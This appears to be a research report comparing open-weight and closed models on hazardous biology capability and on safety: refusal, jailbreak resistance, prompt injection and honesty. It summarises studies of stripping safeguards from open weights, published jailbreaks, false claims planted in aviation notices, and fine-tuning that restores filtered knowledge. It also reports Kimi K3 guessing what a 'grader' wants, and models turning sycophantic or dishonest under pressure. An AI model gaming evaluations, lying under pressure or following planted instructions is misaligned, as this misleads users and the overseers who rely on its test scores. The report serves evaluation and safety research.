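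The comparisons above are between models from different developers. Within one family, more parameters clearly raise WMDP scores, and the two gpt-oss models show a similar effect in health, a subject close to biology. On HealthBench, which grades answers in realistic medical conversations, OpenAI reports 57.6% for the larger model and 42.5% for the smaller. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the scores are 30.0% and 10.8%. More reasoning closed the gap between the two models in software engineering, but here the larger model at its lowest reasoning setting still beat the smaller one at its highest by more than ten points. This is only one pair of models on a test of medical advice, but it suggests that reasoning can't easily make up for biomedical facts that a small model never stored.

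OpenAI's comparison provides almost no evidence on whether release date predicts scores, because all four open-weight models came out within ten weeks of each other, between late May and early August 2025.

#### The worst-case result

OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned model scored below the experts on ProtocolQA. In hacking, it improved only slightly and stayed behind o3. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open-weight models but would not advance it much.

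The comparison with other open-weight models probably favors gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the others and gave most of them no web access. Web access alone raised gpt-oss's tacit-knowledge score by about eight points, as much as o3's lead over DeepSeek R1-0528. On ProtocolQA, where o3 led DeepSeek by 15 points, it added only about three, so web access is unlikely to explain o3's advantage in troubleshooting.

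METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods under a non-disclosure agreement, was more concerned about how OpenAI reached its verdict. It had asked for clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert baselines a model must beat. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the level that would have stopped the release.

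Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each model only by what it adds to those already available. If every release is slightly better than the last, each can look harmless by that standard even though the small gains add up to a dangerous level. They therefore argue that developers should also consider a model's absolute ability.

### What newer models score

Newer closed models have scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's best-known benchmark, which asks how to fix problems in practical virology. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the benchmark, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. A year later, in April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had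 taken the test.

If the two scores are comparable, the best closed models gained about eight points in a year. At that rate, each point is worth

12 / 8.2 ≈ 1.5 months

A two-point error in an open-weight model's score would therefore change its estimated lag by three months. Many VCT questions also include a photograph, and text-only models can't attempt those. The testers had to give gpt-oss a subset of 101 questions without images, so its score isn't comparable with a result on the full test.

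Newer models don't score higher on every biology test. On SecureBio's test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 (56.2%) and GPT-5.4 (57.2%). The older models refused about 16% of the questions, and SecureBio left those questions out of their scores, so some of the difference may come from which questions they answered.

The clearest 2026 result for open-weight models comes from *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data. Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of LatchBio's tests, which cover short tasks in drug research and the analysis of large biological datasets. Moonshot scheduled the release of K3's weights for 27 July, 172 days (about 5.7 months) after Opus 4.6 came out. This implied lag is within the range for hacking, but the tests measure useful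 research skills rather than misuse, and an older closed model might have done just as well.

LatchBio also found a reason to doubt Kimi K3's scores. In its 2,544 runs, the model often referred to a "grader" and tried to work out what answer the test's author wanted, even when no grader existed. LatchBio had not noticed this in any other model. A model that has learned to guess what a grader wants may do worse on a scientist's questions, which have no grader. If so, K3's real lag in biology is longer than its scores suggest.

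The lag was shorter on some tests in the 2025 comparison. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about level with o3 on average, less than four months after o3's release, but it still trailed o3 on the two troubleshooting tests.

CAISI's wider evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found an overall lag of about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* lists natural science among the model's strongest areas, so its lag in biology may be shorter. But CAISI's science test includes olympiad problems as well as research questions, and it combines physics, chemistry and biology, so a high score could come mostly from physics.

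Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested in July that Kimi K3 might have closed the eight-month gap. It noted that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a public leaderboard of text models. LatchBio's results put K3 level with a model from February, which suggests that K3 ranked lower in biology than in general conversation.

SecureBio has launched a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies and combines their results into a single biology index. It tests every model with the same settings, which would remove one of the main problems with the comparisons above. When SecureBio announced the dashboard, it reported that the best models had passed its expert baselines and were still improving, but it did not say how far behind open-weight models were.

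Any such lag may also grow, since NTI expects gaps in biological data to widen the divide between open and proprietary AI. If the most useful new data comes from private laboratories, an open-weight developer can't catch up just by training a larger model on public text.

### Chemistry

Evidence on chemistry is even scarcer. OpenAI's risk category is called "Biological and Chemical", but the five main tests in the gpt-oss model card are all about biology. Good results in virology are weak evidence of ability in chemistry, which draws on different facts and laboratory skills.

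The best recent evidence comes from the chemistry part of WMDP, where GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 score almost the same despite differing in size and release date. The two GLM models share a base, so their similar scores again suggest that post-training adds few new facts.

These scores aren't enough to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones in chemistry, because they don't show when a closed model first reached the same level. Chemistry also has no well-known test that, like the VCT, has practical questions and a published expert score.

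### Do higher scores help people in a laboratory?

Higher test scores don't show that a beginner can use a model's answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, from the largest randomised trial of its kind.

The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one. They received goals and an inventory of materials but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

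The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models available included o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the VCT.

#### What the trial can and can't rule out

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI models had doubled the odds of success, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, or nine or ten people out of 77. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected.

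The results for individual tasks suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got at least that far. Combining all five tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6, which would be a substantial benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main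 result.

#### Why expert-level answers did not produce expert-level work

Experts write the test questions, using the right terms and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often got details wrong on the DNA assembly task, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the others did. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a careful hand movement or a healthy dish of cells looks like.

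Poor elicitation may also have contributed. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often be the easiest way to show a model what had gone wrong. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would not have been enough.

Participants in the trial also didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and some of their tasks were simpler than those in a real attempt. Even complete success would not have shown that a beginner could carry out the whole process alone.

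#### Does the result still hold for newer models?

The main objection to relying on the trial is that its models are from mid-2025 and later ones are stronger. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, its biologists found that this later closed model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although the experts still had to contribute their own work. SecureBio has also confirmed in a laboratory that AI-written protocols work, according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Hong and colleagues accept the point about newer models and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

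These findings are consistent with the trial, because experts can correct a model's mistakes and novices often can't. Better models might therefore help trained people well before they make novices capable. But if newer models make fewer mistakes, novices will have fewer to catch, and a small benefit at each step could add up to many more people finishing.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Open-weight models, which anyone can run without a developer's filters, have since reached similar scores on some tests.

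Hong and colleagues' trial can't show whether a higher score leads to more success in the lab, because participants could switch freely between models, and newer ones, including GPT-5, became available to the whole AI group partway through. To test this, researchers would need to give different groups of novices models of different sizes or ages.

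## Are larger or newer models safer?

Larger models usually refuse harmful requests more firmly than smaller ones from the same developer, if the developer gave them safety training. Newer models are not reliably safer than older ones. On most tests, safety depends more on the developer than on model size or release date.

"Safety" covers several properties, and a model can improve on one without improving on the others. A model with good refusals turns down harmful requests from its user. A model that resists manipulation ignores hostile instructions that someone else has planted in a web page or email it reads. An honest model gives the user the same answer with or without pressure.

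Once a model's weights are public, its refusals are less durable than its honesty or its resistance to hijacking. Someone who wants help with an attack has a reason to remove the refusals, and can do so. An ordinary user has no reason to make a model less honest or easier to hijack, so those protections tend to survive release.

### Refusal and the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues measured refusal in the same ten Llama and Qwen models whose WMDP accuracy they tested. They had a language model write 1,111 open-ended questions: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. A second model judged whether each answer complied with the request. The team then removed the ten models' safeguards and asked the questions again.

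To estimate how much dangerous help a model would actually give, they multiplied two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference between a model's score multiplied by its compliance rate with safeguards and the same product without them. For example, the released Llama-3.3 70B scores 82% in biology and complies with 18% of the biology requests, which gives 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.15. Without safeguards, it complies with 99%, which gives 0.82 × 0.99 ≈ 0.81, so its safety gap is 0.66.

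The table applies this calculation to the biology results. For each model without safeguards, it uses the modified version that complied most often. The gaps were calculated from unrounded products.

| Model | Compliance as released | Compliance without safeguards | Effective capability as released | Effective capability without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 2% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
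| Llama-3.2 3B | 3% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 18% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 75% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 43% | 99% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 20% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
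| Qwen-2.5 72B | 21% | 98% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Size had no clear effect on refusal in the released Llama models. Four of the five complied with at most 3% of requests, and the exception was the second largest. In the Qwen family, larger models refused more requests. The two smallest answered about three-quarters of them, and the two largest answered about a fifth.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. The Qwen results support this, but largely because the bigger models refuse more as released. The gap grew by 0.55 between the 1.5B and 72B models, and better refusals accounted for about 0.33 of that. The 0.5B model refused so little that removing its safeguards added nothing.

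Llama's gap doubled between 1B and 8B and then stopped growing. Without safeguards, the 8B model showed more knowledge than the 1B model and complied more often. The 1B model's compliance may have been lower partly because some of its answers were too poor for the judge to count as help. Compliance without safeguards was already near its maximum at 8B, so the rise in effective capability from 0.73 at 8B to 0.81 at 70B reflects only higher WMDP accuracy. The 405B model's measured gap is probably too low, because the team couldn't use all of its safeguard-removal methods on a model that large. At 99% compliance, the gap would be 0.82.

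The safety gap shows how far a test of the released model understates what a modified copy can do. A wide gap is not bad in itself. If Meta had released the 70B model without safeguards, its gap would have been zero, but anyone could have used its full capability, scored at 0.81, from the first day. The score without safeguards is more useful for judging the danger of an open-weight model, and it mostly rises with size.

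The product is also a crude measure. A model with no relevant knowledge that answered every question would score 0.25 by guessing. Correcting for guessing makes the effect of size larger. Without safeguards, Llama's 70B model scores 2.2 times as high as the 1B model before the correction and 2.7 times as high after it. Dombrowski and colleagues add that a model might do worse on dangerous questions than on WMDP's harmless ones. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to withstand tampering.

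### Size and jailbreaks

Asking a model directly is the mildest test of its refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around them, often by wrapping the request in a role-play or a false justification. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, gave 12 models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside jailbreaks that other people had already published. These are the results for nine open-weight models:

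| Model | Total parameters | Plain requests that succeeded | Jailbroken requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
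| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% |

Larger models resisted jailbreaks much better within both families, but size predicted resistance poorly across families. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini did better than Mixtral 8x7B, which has 12 times as many parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 did no better than a Qwen model about a ninth of its size. Mixtral's result is less surprising given that it uses only about 13 billion parameters for each token. It is also the oldest model in the study, so its weakness may come from older safety training.

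The jailbreaks raised the odds of success against every model by a factor of 6 to 18. This factor differed little between small and large models once Pal allowed for plausible errors by the automated judge. A large model is therefore safer mainly because requests without a jailbreak succeed less often against it.

Factors other than size could have contributed to the trend. Pal ran the small models in compressed form on one graphics card but used online services for the large ones, and some of those services may add their own filters. The judge was also less reliable on small models, which often gave confused answers. Nearly a third of the 0.5B Qwen model's replies to jailbreaks were neither a clear refusal nor clear help. Even if none of those replies counted as successes, the jailbreak success rate would be about 40%, compared with 11% for the 72B model, so confused answers can't explain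 the whole difference.

Resistance to jailbreaks also varied by subject. Jailbreaks got cybercrime help from the 0.5B model 88% of the time, but help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons only 54% of the time. For Llama's 70B model, the figures were 21% and 10%. Developers may have focused more of their safety training on weapons, though Pal notes that the weapons requests may simply have looked more harmful.

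Pal's compliance rates for plain requests are very different from the Safety Gap study's, even for the same models. The 0.5B Qwen model complied 12% of the time in Pal's test and 74% of the time in the biology part of the Safety Gap study. For Llama, the two studies found opposite effects of size. Pal found the 1B model more compliant than the 70B (16% against 3%), while the Safety Gap study found it less compliant than the same 70B version (2% against 39%). The studies used different requests and different judges, and a compliance rate is meaningful only for the set of requests used to measure it. Pal's requests came from well-known public collections, which developers may have used to train refusals.

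#### Why studies of robustness disagree

Earlier results conflict too. According to Pal's review, the paper on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, found no link between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Among models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, the success rate of one automated attack rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

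The most useful explanation comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Their main experiments used Pythia, an open research family of models, with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and no safety training. They trained the models on simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam, then added short strings of text, chosen by an algorithm, to make the models change their answers.

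Larger models were not always more robust to the attack. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the smallest model was fooled almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size. In comparing the lengths of words, size made no difference.

The pattern was much clearer in Qwen2.5 chat models, which had been through safety training. The team's attacks on their refusals succeeded steadily less often as size rose from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The reason seems to be that safety training is more effective on larger models. When the team trained models on examples of attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples to learn to resist them. If so, a developer who does little safety training gets little safety benefit from a larger model.

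Larger models still take more computing power to train, and smaller ones gained more resistance for the same amount of computing. At every size that Howe and colleagues studied, attackers gained more than defenders if both doubled their computing power. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, a large enough model could take more computing power to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested.

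*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation it took to attack Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more computation to attack, but the increase depended on the kind of attack, and resistance to jailbreaks did not improve to the same degree. This could partly explain why studies disagree, because Pal used fixed, published jailbreaks, which a larger model may detect more easily than an attack that an algorithm has tailored to it.

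Small samples also make the evidence noisier. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the rank correlation between size and attack success across seven models was −0.64, which suggests that larger models are safer, but with so few models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time. Attacks also succeeded twice as often against Mistral's 7B model (62.0%) as against a Llama model less than half its size (30.8%).

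### Do newer models refuse more?

The Safety Gap study contains one clean comparison by release date, between Meta's Llama-3.1 70B (July 2024) and Llama-3.3 70B (December 2024). The newer model answered 18% of the biology requests, compared with 39% for the older one, and also refused more requests in chemistry and cybersecurity. Meta therefore reduced the model's compliance without changing its size or, judging by WMDP, its hazardous knowledge.

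Broader surveys don't show the same improvement. In 2025 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, began tracking models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its first report, for the third quarter of that year, found that models trained to reason at length before answering were far more capable than others but about equally safe. It also found that models had barely improved in a year at refusing harmful chemistry requests.

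Safety varied widely between models. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, while 35% refused less than 20% of the time. When Concordia also tried 31 kinds of jailbreak, only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resistance, and a fifth of all models scored below 60.

A developer's newer models could be more or less risky than its earlier ones, and release date alone would not have shown which. Concordia combines capability and safety scores into an index of risk. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, the index rose sharply and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry. For Tencent's Hunyuan models, it rose steeply in biology.

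Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) seems more pessimistic. It covers 18 models, 13 of them open-weight, and reports that safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion between AI agents gradually fell in newer models. However, the hacking tests measure whether a model can solve security puzzles and carry out attacks, so a lower safety score in hacking may mean only that newer models are more capable. It is little evidence that they refuse less.

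#### GLM-5.2: two tests of one newer model

GLM-5.2 shows how much the wording of a request matters. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often left its answers without enough detail to be much use to an attacker.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, none with a stated malicious purpose. The model had up to 300 turns and never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested but less often than the other Chinese ones.

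When the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, the model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

The two evaluations are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like ExploitBench's, were not openly malicious. Attackers can also leave out their purpose, so GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious requests give limited protection. But if the model refused so many requests that SaferAI couldn't test it, many defenders couldn't use it either.

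CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service, but tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on. The comparison fairly reflects what a user gets in each case, but it is weak evidence about whose training produced better refusals. CAISI also left the safeguards inside GLM-5.2's weights intact, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

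Axios reported a delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but the delay did not make the model's safeguards hard to bypass. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the strength of safeguards varies hugely with the developer, the type of request and whether the weights are open.

Some evidence suggests that newer models are safer. Pal cites a 2026 review that found recent leading models resist jailbreaks far better than older ones, and attributed this to newer safety training and more testing by hired attackers. That finding concerns the most advanced models, from the developers that spend the most on this work, and Concordia's results suggest that it doesn't extend to the rest of the field.

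### Resistance to manipulation

A model that works as an agent reads emails, web pages and files that other people wrote. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in that material, and a vulnerable model follows it as if it came from the user. This differs from a failure to refuse because the victim is usually the user.

*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (Brooker, 2026) tested this with NOTAMs, the official notices that warn pilots of hazards such as a closed runway. Each model had to judge how safe an airport was from a set of notices, one of which contained a planted false claim, such as an invented exemption from a runway closure. The attack succeeded if the model's conclusion relied on that claim.

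In a comparison of seven open-weight models, size made no visible difference:

| Model | Size as listed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 63.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 63.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 56.7% |

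With about 140 attempts per model, each figure has a margin of error of around eight points, so the differences could all be chance. The rank correlation between model size and attack success is −0.43, but this ranks Llama 4 Scout by its active parameters. Ranking it by its total of 109 billion parameters weakens the correlation to −0.21. With seven models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

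Brooker treats this result as rough, with good reason. The comparison had no matching set of clean notices, so the models may have made some of the mistakes counted as successes anyway. The two gpt-oss models could also write four times as much text as the others. The planted phrases came from an automated search for text that would fool Llama 3.1 8B, which may be why that model did worst. These problems could hide a modest effect of size, but an effect as large as the one Pal found for jailbreaks would probably have shown up.

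Brooker's second experiment, which used real notices from the US Federal Aviation Administration, allows a rough comparison by date. It included two open-weight models of similar size, gpt-oss-20b from August 2025 and the much newer Qwen3.8 27B. The planted text now imitated the clipped style of genuine notices. Out of 80 attacks, the older model understated the danger 31 times and the newer one 29 times. The older model passed false information on to the crew 26 times and the newer one 28 times.

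The newer model did have an advantage once Brooker added a written rule that free text can't override a notice's official code. On attacks written after Brooker finalized the rule, Qwen3.8 understated the danger in 2 of 40 cases and gpt-oss-20b in 7. None of the five closed models in the experiment failed under the rule. Without it, they had ranged from very good to poor. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on planted text in 6% of attacks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did so in 40%, more than either open-weight model, so being new and closed was not enough to make a model resistant.

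*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger data set, drawn from a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. More capable models were somewhat harder to attack on average, but there were many exceptions and little consistent relationship. The results by release date were similar. Reasoning for longer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist attacks only slightly, and OpenAI's o3-mini hardly at all.

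There has been some progress over time. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) finds that prompt injection had become less successful as training methods improved. It adds that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, this would take a success rate of only

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%

per attempt. A model can therefore look secure in a test that allows one try and still fail against someone who keeps trying. With an open-weight model, an attacker can also rehearse on a private copy, where nobody sees the failed attempts.

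CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on GLM-5.2, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It is hard to tell whether its advantage over the other open-weight models comes from its release date or from Z.ai's training, since those models came from other developers.

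### Honesty

For honesty, the answer depends on whether a test measures a model's knowledge or how the model uses it. TruthfulQA, an older and widely used test, has 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Bigger models tend to score higher, but greater factual knowledge alone can raise a model's score.

Tests of behaviour are less favourable to capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer the user seemed to prefer. This is worrying because a more capable model can presumably answer more questions correctly, and so has more correct answers to abandon.

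Concordia used a newer test, MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers without that pressure, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times doesn't count as dishonest. Only four of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50. Many of these models were among the most capable of 2025, so general progress had clearly not solved the problem of dishonesty.

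### The safetywashing argument

Ren and colleagues checked how many supposed safety tests really measure general ability. They call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. If a new model scores higher on a safety test only because it is larger, the developer can advertise the result without having done any safety work.

The researchers gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and statistically combined the results into one capability score per model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the results of each safety test. They did the same for training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the models.

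In the table, a higher score on every test means a safer model. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models looked safer.

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral knowledge) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench (giving answers that people like) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
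| Resistance to jailbreaks, three attack sets | −0.28 to −0.43 | −0.09 to −0.23 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP chemistry (lacking hazardous knowledge) | −0.81 | −0.83 |
| WMDP biology (lacking hazardous knowledge) | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 0.68. ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores therefore correlated more strongly with capability than general ability tests do with one another on average. Ren and colleagues found this kind of correlation with capability in about half of the safety tests they examined.

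Parameter count alone predicts dual-use capability poorly across developers, but ranking these models by training compute gives almost the same order as ranking them by their WMDP scores for hazardous biology knowledge. The models all date from mid-2024 or earlier, before long reasoning and heavy post-training became common, so the link between compute and hazardous knowledge may be weaker now.

#### How a safety score can hide a capability score

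Ren and colleagues give a neat example from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, averages the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a perfectly calibrated model that is right with probability p, it comes to

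p × (1 − p)

The first model has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The more accurate model appears much better, although confidence matches accuracy equally well in both. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy.

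#### Replies and later tests

Ren and colleagues largely accept that a safety gain is still a gain if it comes from greater capability. A person who gets fewer false answers from a larger model is better off, whatever the cause. But they argue that such problems will shrink as models improve anyway, so safety researchers should focus on those that won't. They add that a developer shouldn't claim credit for safety work because of a score that rose with capability.

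The correlations also come from one group of models and could change with training methods. For example, a developer could train a highly capable model extensively to refuse harmful requests, which would weaken or reverse the link between capability and jailbreak resistance. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as new methods come into use.

Jailbreak resistance is a good test of this reply because later results differ from those of Ren and colleagues. They found that more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly less, though with 26 models, correlations near −0.3 are hard to distinguish from zero. Pal found that resistance improved strongly with size within two model families, while the 2025 competition showed a weak relationship across developers. These results would be consistent if resistance comes from safety training. Models in the same family would get broadly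 similar safety training, and the larger ones would learn more from it, but differences in training between developers would hide that effect. One of the most capable models in Ren and colleagues' study was a Mixtral model, and an earlier Mixtral resisted jailbreaks poorly in Pal's study.

Concordia's reasoning models gained a great deal of capability but almost no safety, which is further evidence that safety does not simply increase with capability. Safetywashing is therefore less of a concern for tests of refusal than for tests of knowledge, because a developer can't expect a higher refusal score just from making a model more capable.

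Ren and colleagues argue that better safety scores do not necessarily mean lower overall risk, which may be their most important claim for open-weight models. As models become more capable, they can become more truthful while also gaining knowledge that is useful for weapons. A user who downloads the weights can remove the model's refusals without losing that knowledge.

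## How do training data and fine-tuning distort the comparison?

Two models of the same size and release date can differ in hazardous knowledge as much as two models with a fivefold difference in size, because their developers trained them on different text. Training on test-like tasks and leaked test questions tends to inflate newer models' scores, while removing hazardous text from the training data lowers them. Training on a stronger model's outputs can bring real gains, but it hides how much computing those gains took.

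### Filtered training data

Some developers try to stop a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web and scientific text, and the others on the same kind of text with most of the dual-use biology removed.

To build the filter, the team used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the hazardous topics that WMDP covers. The strict version of the filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. A less strict version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared many of them for training. The team trained every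 model on 550 billion tokens.

| Training data | WMDP biology, all questions | Harder subset, options shown | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strict filter | 40% | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Gentler filter | 41% | 34% | 27% | 58% |

Guessing would score 25% in the first three columns. The harder subset leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. When the options are hidden, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. The filtered models fell to chance only in this format, and scored about ten points above chance when the options were shown. Filtering barely lowered scores on the general tests, which cover academic knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

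On the full test, the strict filter lowered the score by 12.9 points. Among the smaller Llama models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 18 points in biology, so the loss is about what one would expect from shrinking the model by a factor of

10^(12.9/18) ≈ 5

The two scales seem comparable, since O'Brien and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B a score of 72% and FAR.AI gives it 73%.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid a different defence that the team had added to the unfiltered model.

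O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much in absolute terms. Their attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, and point out that WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. That difficulty may protect against an amateur, but it is less reassuring against a group with its own biologists.

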